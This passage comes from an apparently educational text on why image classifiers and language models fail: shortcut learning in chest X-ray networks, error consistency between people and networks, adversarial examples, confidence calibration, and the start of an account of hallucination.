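For a network with CLIP's original accuracy, the 2019 line predicts 55.7% on the new photographs, and CLIP scored about six points higher. After ordinary fine-tuning, the line predicts 70.0%, almost exactly what CLIP scored. Fine-tuning made CLIP better at ImageNet but removed most of its advantage over the older networks and lowered its accuracy on paintings and cartoons by 12 points. A company that fine-tunes a broad model for one job could likewise make it less accurate on other inputs without noticing, if it tests the model only on that job's data.

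### Unusual backgrounds and angles

Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same, but in 2019 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, deliberately changed the features that might serve as shortcuts. They collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, such as a chair lying on its side. The objects were mostly ordinary indoor things, and 18,574 of the photographs belong to 113 categories that also appear in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The licence forbids developers to fine-tune models on the photographs, so that the collection remains a test.

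*ObjectNet* reports that networks' performance on its photographs was 40–45% lower than on other tests. Dependence on familiar backgrounds and angles may explain only part of this drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) point out that the networks had learned from pictures of mostly single objects, while many ObjectNet photographs show cluttered rooms. The original researchers gave the networks the whole scene instead of cropping each picture to the object in question. A network that answers "table" for a teapot on a table may have recognised both objects.

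This criticism affects the explanation more than the practical result. Someone who points a phone at a teapot in a messy kitchen gets the wrong answer whichever explanation is right. But the remedy would be different, since cropping the picture would help with clutter but not with a chair on its side.

### Pneumonia at another hospital

A study of hospital X-rays provides a clearer case, because the researchers could identify the shortcut and control its strength. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

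They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen film with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on films from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana.

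A rule that ignores the lungs and always ranks Mount Sinai films above NIH films can do surprisingly well on the mixed films. About 92% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If each pneumonia film is paired at random with a film from the other group, the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH in roughly 73% of pairs, which the rule ranks correctly. In another 25%, both films come from the same place, so the ranking is random and correct half the time. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they tried it.

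A network could easily learn to recognise which hospital a film came from. One trained by Zech and colleagues correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, because it looked different at different hospitals. But the network didn't need the marker, because most regions of an NIH film were enough to identify its source.

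This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from those sources | AUC in Indiana |
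|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing which hospital a film came from did not help predict the diagnosis, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on films from its own sources. As the hospital became a better predictor, the network scored higher on films from its own sources and lower on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network was using the source of the film, since little else differed between the training sets.

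Networks trained on films from a single source gave less consistent results. The NIH-trained and Mount Sinai-trained networks each did significantly worse on the other source's films, but neither did significantly worse on Indiana's. Only 39 of Indiana's films showed pneumonia, so the comparison could have missed a moderate drop there. The labels also varied between sources. Software extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, which probably explains part of that hospital's very high pneumonia rate.

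For a radiologist in Indiana, the practical problem would have been false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the network's threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonias at each site. In Indiana it caught 38 of the 39 but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

A network can also encounter unfamiliar films at the hospital that supplied its training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, whose data were collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

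### Subgroups hidden by the average

The combined AUC of 0.931 for NIH and Mount Sinai was misleading even before anyone tested the network in Indiana. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. The combined figure can be higher than both because many of the pairs of films used to calculate it contain one from each hospital, and the shortcut helps the network rank the films in those pairs correctly. A radiologist at either hospital only compares patients within that hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help.

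Seen this way, the network didn't get worse in Indiana. Its score of 0.815 there was slightly higher than its score within either original hospital. The combined test had already overstated the network's ability to read lungs, and the Indiana test made this obvious.

Similar differences can exist within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common in the ward films (41.1%) than in the emergency films (32.8%).

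A subgroup may also consist of the patients who most need the network. Zech and colleagues discuss the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many training X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube already in place, so a network may learn to find tubes instead. In a hypothetical test of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 have a tube, and the network finds 76 of them but only 10 of the 20 without one. It finds 86% overall, but it would find only half in an emergency department where nobody has received a tube yet. Testing at a second hospital wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because doctors there also treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so the shortcut would still work.

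The remedy is to report accuracy separately for patients with and without tubes, but someone must first suspect that tubes matter. Some shortcuts rely on features that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) notes that networks can identify a patient's sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. If a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, a network could use sex as a shortcut without radiologists being able to tell.

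### Whether the remedies last

When developers know about a shortcut, they can try to make it useless. Doctors usually take chest X-rays from behind, but often from the front if the patient is too ill to stand, so the direction is a clue to how ill the patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to give answers that don't depend on the direction. This network did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary network and earlier methods for the same problem.

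That is encouraging, but it deals with one known shortcut. Achara and colleagues cite growing evidence that gains from such methods don't necessarily persist after a real change in the data. Alavi gives a mathematical reason why fixing one shortcut can make some errors worse in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). Other researchers had already seen this and named it the Whac-a-Mole effect.

In Alavi's simplified model, each cue that is right with probability *p* counts as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points for or against an answer, and the network follows the total. In the cow example, the outline is right 90% of the time and is worth 2.2 points, while the ground is right 95% of the time and is worth 2.9. Suppose the cows usually have ear tags and the camels usually don't, so that the tag is right 85% of the time and is worth 1.7. Take a cow with a tag on a beach. The outline and tag give 3.9 points for "cow"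 and the sand gives 2.9 for "camel", so the network is right. If the developers train the network to ignore the tags, "cow" gets only 2.2 points and the network labels the same animal a camel. Training it to ignore the tags was still the right step, since Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst-off group never falls in this model as developers deal with more shortcuts. But a developer who tested only on tagged cows would conclude that the change had made the network worse.

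Alavi also tried to automate the repair. The software looks for possible shortcuts in the network's mistakes, edits the suspicious feature in the training images and retrains the network. It beat ordinary training on five of six standard tests, but did less well than when the researcher supplied exact editing tools. The edits have to be reliable. In one simulation with otherwise perfect data, accuracy on the worst-off group fell to zero when a single edit among 1,000 examples changed the object but kept its old label.

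### Whether more data solves the problem

A simpler solution might be to collect enough photographs to include cows on every kind of ground. CLIP's results support this idea to some extent, as do those of the recent chatbots that described Murlidaran and Eckstein's unpublished photographs almost as well as people did. But Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset becomes many times larger, because the same biases remain in it. Most cow photographs on the web probably show grass, so most of those in a larger collection probably would too.

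More recently, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied robot control programs trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot tasks. In a simulated kitchen, they told three of these programs to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went to pick up a can of Coke. Both tasks were in the training data, but different laboratories had recorded them, and the programs apparently responded to the look of the scene and ignored the instruction.

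Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection was put together. It combines many smaller datasets, each with little variety and hardly any overlap with the others. They measure how much an irrelevant feature, such as the camera position, reveals about a relevant one, such as the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two datasets with nothing in common, the result is:

shared information = 4 / (*C* + 4)

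*C* is the total variety within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has only one camera position and one task, *C* is 0 and the shared information is 1, so the camera position fully identifies the task. If each has eight equally common camera positions and eight equally common tasks, *C* is 12 and the shared information is 0.25. Overlap between the datasets lowers the upper limit further. Recording more examples of the same task from the same position does not change the shared information. When the researchers edited existing recordings to add variety and make the datasets more alike, the programs relied less on shortcuts, both in simulation and on a real robot.

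More data help if they include the missing combinations, such as cows on sand, but they can also introduce a new shortcut. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had more films, and more varied ones, than a network trained at one hospital. But because the two hospitals had different pneumonia rates, the network could improve its predictions by learning which hospital a film came from. Adding a third hospital with its own rate might only have given the network another hospital to recognise.

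## Errors that people would not make

An experienced radiologist knows which films are hard to read, and she might decide to check the network mainly on those. That works only if the network tends to fail on the films she finds hard. She can't determine this from its error rate, because a person and a network can each misread ten films out of 100 without misreading any of the same ones.

### Measuring shared errors

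Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*. Two judges, who may be people or networks, classify the same images, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Accurate judges agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so the measure allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. For judges with accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, that is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

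c_exp = *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the room left for it:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the judges are right and wrong on the same images, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. If two judges each get 90 of 100 images right, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

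| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 87 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |

Judges who share one error agree about 82 of the 100 images, yet κ is 0.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. If two judges are equally accurate, and one copies the other's answer on some of the images and decides independently on the rest, κ is the share of answers copied. We would expect the seven shared errors in the table if one judge had copied two-thirds of the time.

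The measure is noisy. In the table, one more shared error would raise κ by 0.11. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 images, chosen so that the judges get around 75% of them right.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the much deeper networks of the late 2010s. They used four kinds of image: ordinary photographs, line drawings, black silhouettes, and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture from the 2018 study of texture bias. Two people classified the ordinary photographs, and ten classified each of the other kinds.

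On all three kinds of altered image, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Agreement between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the conflicting pictures. For the conflicting pictures, the averages were:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
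| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |

CORnet-S was modelled on the visual system of primates and led a ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. Yet its errors were nearly the same as those of ResNet-50, and no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, from 2012. Networks that did better on ImageNet made errors more like people's only on silhouettes. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks agreed with people slightly less.

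The highest possible κ is below 1 when two judges differ in accuracy. People matched the shape in about 78% of the conflicting pictures and ResNet-50 in 18%, so at most they could be right together on 18% and wrong together on 22%, which makes c_obs 0.40. With c_exp at 0.32, κ can't exceed about 0.12. ResNet-50's 0.068 was more than half of that, so comparing it with the 0.331 between two people exaggerates the difference. Klein and colleagues make the same general point about a later and larger set of comparisons, where people differed less in accuracy from one another than from the networks.

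Even so, the difference is probably real. Geirhos and colleagues also found a gap on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate, at roughly 96%, but this is weak evidence because it comes from two people and few errors. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the larger data set, which covers 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image, and found that people still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. Many of the differences between networks, however, could have arisen by chance.

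### Image generators used as classifiers

All these networks were trained to label pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested networks trained to make pictures from written descriptions. With two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to a test image and had the network remove it once for each possible label, guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a dog" or "A bad photo of a cat". They took the label whose result was closest to the original as the network's answer. A third network, Parti, could calculate directly how probable an image was under each description.

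They used the same 17 kinds of altered image, for which 90 people had supplied 85,120 answers.

| Network | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B (a very large classifier) | 84% | 0.20 |
| Parti | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |

Imagen's errors were closer to people's than those of any earlier network, but Jaini and colleagues report that it still agreed with people substantially less than people agreed with each other. Unequal accuracy can't explain much of that gap, since Imagen was nearly as accurate as people overall. The largest classifier got the most answers right, but its errors were no more like people's than ResNet-50's were. The ceiling may again be part of the reason, because a network that is more accurate than people can't share all their errors.

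The approach was too slow for practical use because the network had to work through every possible answer for each image. All three generators were also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they had trouble drawing an upside-down dog on request.

### Blurred and noisy photographs

For several years, blur and noise were the standard way to show that networks recognise images differently from people. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online and taught them to recognise ten breeds of dog, using 25 photographs of each breed. The participants then classified blurred and noisy photographs. They saw the most distorted version of each photograph first, then clearer versions until they classified it correctly, so that they could not rely on having seen a clearer one. Three networks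 went through the same procedure.

People got 93% of the undistorted practice photographs right, and the networks did about as well on clean images. On distorted images the networks did far worse, even after further training on blurred or noisy photographs. Noise reduced the networks' accuracy more than blur did, while people had more trouble with blur. Without the further training, the networks put most of the badly distorted dogs into one or two breeds. The breeds that people confused with each other correlated little with those the networks confused. At least 90% of people correctly identified some photographs that a network got wrong, and a network correctly identified others that people got wrong.

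That gap has since closed, at least for classification. Imagen was as good as people on blurred images in 2023. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), blur and noise no longer count as unfamiliar, because networks now learn from huge collections of web images that include plenty of blurred and noisy ones. The paper therefore introduces six stranger distortions. One covers the picture with hundreds of small patches from other photographs, and another uses a checkerboard to make neighbouring squares much lighter or darker. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, choosing from 16 categories, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

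| | Average accuracy over the six distortions |
|---|---|
| Best network (EVA-G) | 67.5% |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues deliberately made the most distorted images nearly impossible to recognize. People did about as well as the best networks when the distortion broke up the whole image, but the networks did far better when something covered the object or the lighting changed. At the highest setting, the patches hid about 92% of the object, and some networks still classified it correctly, apparently from the remaining background.

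The networks' errors remained unlike people's. Error consistency between networks and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks have overtaken people without becoming more like them. Only one person saw each image, so their experiment can't show how far that range falls below the agreement between two people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) treats human agreement as the upper limit for any network, which seems the right comparison.

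### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an image that somebody has altered slightly to make a particular network get it wrong. Unlike blur, the change is designed for that network, and it can be too small for a person to see.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers. Suppose the network's score for "panda" is 3 points higher than its score for "gibbon", and that this difference is a weighted sum of the numbers, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, always in the direction that favours "gibbon". Each change shifts the difference by only 0.00004 points, but together they shift it by 150,528 × 0.00004, or about 6 points, so the network now classifies the image as a gibbon.

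Random noise of the same size would be harmless, because about half the changes would push each way and they would nearly cancel out, typically leaving a total of around 0.016 points. This is also why the radiologist is unlikely to meet an adversarial example by accident. For very small changes, a real network behaves enough like a simple weighted sum for this reasoning to apply, even though it has many layers. An attacker who has the network's weights can find which way to change each pixel with the calculus used in training, applied to the pixels instead of the weights.

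Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and included the example that became the standard illustration. GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. When the researchers changed each pixel by roughly one brightness step, the network labelled the photograph a gibbon, although the two versions look identical to a person.

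The main defence is to create such images during training and teach the network the right answers. This helps, but a decade later the problem was still unsolved. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on small pictures in ten categories, which the best ordinary networks almost always classify correctly. Its best defended network classified 74% of them correctly under attack, a record at the time. It estimated that larger networks and more data would raise this to about 90% at most. People would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change such a small picture so much that the old label no longer fits.

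Networks trained to resist attacks also seem to make errors in general that are slightly more like people's. In Jaini and colleagues' tables, the errors of a ResNet-50 trained this way agreed with people's errors at a κ of 0.24, compared with 0.18 for a ResNet-50 without that training. The two networks had almost the same accuracy.

### Easy tasks that newer models still fail

Well-known stories about networks missing a cow on a beach or seeing sheep on an empty hillside come from the 2010s and are poor evidence about current systems. The newer models that Murlidaran and Eckstein tested in 2026 almost never missed or invented an object. In tests from the same year, models still failed at simple visual tasks, but in different ways.

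One such task is following a winding line through a picture, which most people could do by running a finger along it. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave tasks like this to recent models that accept images. In one test the answer was a sequence of eight colours, and each of six models tried 300 images three times. When a model failed on an image, it usually failed again on the next attempt. Consistency between attempts, measured as κ, ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. When two attempts both failed, they produced the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing is very unlikely to explain this, because there are so many possible sequences. If a user asks the model to try again and gets the same answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

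Models also have trouble noticing that a scene doesn't fit together in space. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) found that no model tested came near people's accuracy. People were about equally accurate whatever type of object was out of place, but the models' accuracy varied greatly, so someone who saw a model succeed with one type would have had little idea how it would do with another.

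The models missed most of the inconsistencies that people missed, as well as a great many others. A person could therefore catch a large share of a model's mistakes in this task, but the model would rarely catch a person's.

### Where people and models fail together

The errors of people and language models look more alike in verbal reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to people and to 46 language models with public weights. Changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models, even when the problem seemed to require the same knowledge. The models were also strikingly consistent with one another. The paper notes that some of the supposedly human answers might have come from language models, which could make people and models appear more similar than they are.

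*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers to grid puzzles into seven categories and found that the errors of people and language models were distributed similarly across them. Puzzle order affected the models less, and less consistently, than it affected people.

Neither result contradicts the findings on images. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which may well contain human mistakes in reasoning, but there is no comparable record of how people look at pictures. Similar profiles are also weaker evidence than a high κ. Two students who each make five spelling mistakes and five grammatical mistakes have the same profile, even if they make them in different sentences.

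### What a second judge can correct

Suppose a hospital's neural network misreads ten films in 100, and a radiologist has time to re-read the 20 that look hardest to her. If the network's errors are unrelated to what she finds difficult, she will find two of the ten on average, as many as if she had picked 20 films at random. People nevertheless tend to assume that a machine will make errors on the cases they find hard themselves.

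Because the network's errors differ from the radiologist's, she is also more useful as a second judge, provided that she reads every film. Suppose that she and the network each misread 100 films out of 1,000 and that their errors are independent. They will both be wrong on about ten films and disagree on about 180. If somebody settles each disagreement correctly, about ten errors remain instead of 100. She could more easily anticipate errors that resembled her own, but she would correct fewer of them.

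This benefit depends on someone being able to tell which of them is right. If the hospital settled the 180 disagreements by tossing a coin, it would get about 90 wrong. With the ten shared errors, that makes about 100, as many as the network or the radiologist makes alone. If the person settling them is right 80% of the time, 46 errors remain in total. Anyone who looks at an adversarial panda or a winding line can see the answer, but a faint shadow on a lung is harder to judge.

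The radiologist can also lose the benefit by seeing the network's answer first and adopting it. Klein and colleagues' model of copying gives a rough idea of how much of the benefit is lost. Her accuracy is still 90% in every row below, but she copies the network on some films and reads the others independently.

| Share of films on which she copies the network | Both wrong, per 1,000 films | Disagreements |
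|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 180 |
| 50% | 55 | 90 |
| 90% | 91 | 18 |

Nine times as many errors get past both the network and the radiologist in the last row as in the first. A manager looking only at the last column might miss this and think that both were improving, since they disagree less. The radiologist's accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because it is the same in every row.

A second network is cheaper than a second radiologist, but its errors may not be independent of the first network's. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that combining several networks works best when their errors differ, and the errors of the networks they studied mostly didn't. Newer models have the same problem when they check themselves. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a test in which models had to point to items in a picture, and a second run of the same model repeated between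 64% and 83% of the first run's errors. A second run of GPT-6.1 flagged 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model flagged 14, partly because it flagged more items overall. When both methods accepted the same share of items, the different model caught nine errors and the same model six. With so few errors, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

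## Wrong answers given with high confidence

A radiologist can't easily guess which films a network has misread, but the network gives each film a confidence score, and she could save a great deal of time by re-reading only the films with low scores. This would be safe if the network were almost never wrong when its confidence was high, but many networks don't meet that condition.

### How a network produces a confidence score

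The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a score, which can be any number. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer *k* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

Here *zₖ* is the score for answer *k*, and the sum covers all possible answers. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The highest probability serves as the network's confidence. If "pneumonia" scores 2 and "clear" scores 0, the confidence is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If the scores are 4 and 0, it is 98%. The answer is "pneumonia" both times, because it depends only on which score is higher.

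Training tends to push the scores apart. Classifiers that use softmax usually have a different loss from the squared distance described earlier. For each example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose a network already gets every training film right, always with scores that differ by 2, and gets 10% of new films wrong with the same difference. Doubling the scores changes none of its answers, but it does change the loss:

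| | Error rate | Average loss, scores 2 apart | Average loss, scores 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training films | 0% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| New films | 10% | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The loss for a wrong answer is larger when the network gives it with high confidence, so the loss on new films rises. But gradient descent keeps widening the gap between the scores because it uses only the training films, and the network already gets all of those right.

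*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories. Late in training, its loss on test pictures rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Overfitting had made its probabilities less accurate but not its answers, so a developer who checked only the error rate would have missed the problem.

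### Measuring calibration

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*:

P(answer is right, given that confidence = *p*) = *p*

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80 should be right. The usual measure of how far a network falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

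ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *n*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|

Here *nₘ* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total number of answers. The figures below are invented and describe a network that reads 1,000 chest X-rays.

| Confidence bin | Films | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 70 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 90 |
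| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 50 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8, or 8 percentage points. Average confidence over all the films is 85% and accuracy is 79%, so the network is overconfident by 6 points. That is less than the ECE because the network is underconfident in the lowest bin. If the radiologist reads only the films with a confidence below 90%, she would expect about ten errors from the scores of the 500 she skips, but there are 50.

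A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. If this network gave every film a confidence of 79%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the radiologist decide which films to read. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). The ECE estimate also varies with how the researcher draws the bins.

### Overconfident image networks

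A 2005 study found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two possible answers. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks no longer did. LeNet, a small network with a 1990s design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network made fewer errors, but its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was more than three times as high.

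| Network | Test | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | small pictures, 100 categories | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | small pictures, 100 categories | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and as developers reduced the penalty on large weights. Both results fit the explanation above, since a bigger network can fit all its training examples and a weaker penalty lets its scores grow. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

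*Temperature scaling*, the repair in the last column, divides all the scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest loss on held-back examples, which takes a fraction of a second. With *T* = 2, scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. The method beat more elaborate ones on most of the image tests, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective way to correct confidence after training.

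Dividing the scores by *T* never changes which one is highest, so the network makes the same errors. When there are only two possible answers, it doesn't change how the films rank by confidence either. A radiologist who re-reads the 200 films with the lowest confidence would re-read the same 200 afterwards. The change helps her only if she uses a fixed cut-off, such as 90%, or treats the confidence as a probability.

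### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The developer chooses *T* using familiar examples, and that value may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. They compared an ordinary 50-layer network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities of ten networks that started from different random weights.

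| | Median ECE over the 80 distortions | ECE exceeded on a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| With temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less than on undistorted photographs. In another test, a network predicted whether people would click on advertisements, and the researchers randomly replaced some of its input data. Temperature scaling then raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble did best in most of the tests but needs ten times the computing, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

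Shortcuts can cause severe overconfidence. The imaginary program that recognises cows by the ground beneath them could have 95% confidence on every photograph, matching its accuracy on the held-back ones. In a region where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass, it would be just as confident but nearly always wrong, because the ground determines its confidence as well as its answer.

The problem is worse when none of the possible answers is right. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so a network trained on ten digits has to divide its confidence among those digits even if the picture shows a letter. Ovadia and colleagues wanted to see low confidence on such pictures, but most methods gave high confidence. They also trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, fewer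 than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that several recent families of image networks combined high accuracy with good calibration, which broke the trend of 2017. The best of them did not use the convolutional design common since AlexNet. Pretraining the same type of network on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million improved its accuracy but had no consistent effect on its calibration, so the researchers suspect that the design matters more. Calibration still worsened as photographs became more distorted, but so slowly in some families that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem.

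*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the newest networks shift only slightly towards overconfidence on unfamiliar images, and that some stay underconfident even under severe changes. Their ECE was lower on difficult real-world images than on ordinary ImageNet. This may be partly a coincidence. If a network has 70% confidence and 80% accuracy, and both fall to about 67% on harder images, its calibration has improved although it makes many more errors.

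A network that is well calibrated on average still gives some wrong answers high confidence scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe how software usually accepts confident answers automatically and sets the others aside, so confident errors go through unnoticed. Their method adds a second check, which measures how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembles those of training images it correctly gave the same label. In 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered images, the combination of this check and ordinary confidence separated right from wrong answers at least as well as confidence alone. The gains were largest on natural changes such as unusual backgrounds, but some were well under one percentage point.

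### Why language models invent facts

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong one. Plausible but false answers like these are called *hallucinations*.

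A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words that came next in the training text. After "was born on", that text nearly always continues with a date. A model can therefore lower its loss by giving dates a high probability, even for people whose birthdays it has never encountered.

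Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the trouble does not come specifically from predicting one word at a time. Any system fitted closely to a body of text will have it. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is true. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training source and half random false ones, and use the language model as the judge: if it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, count that as a verdict of "true". Then:

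share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − *V*/*E* − δ

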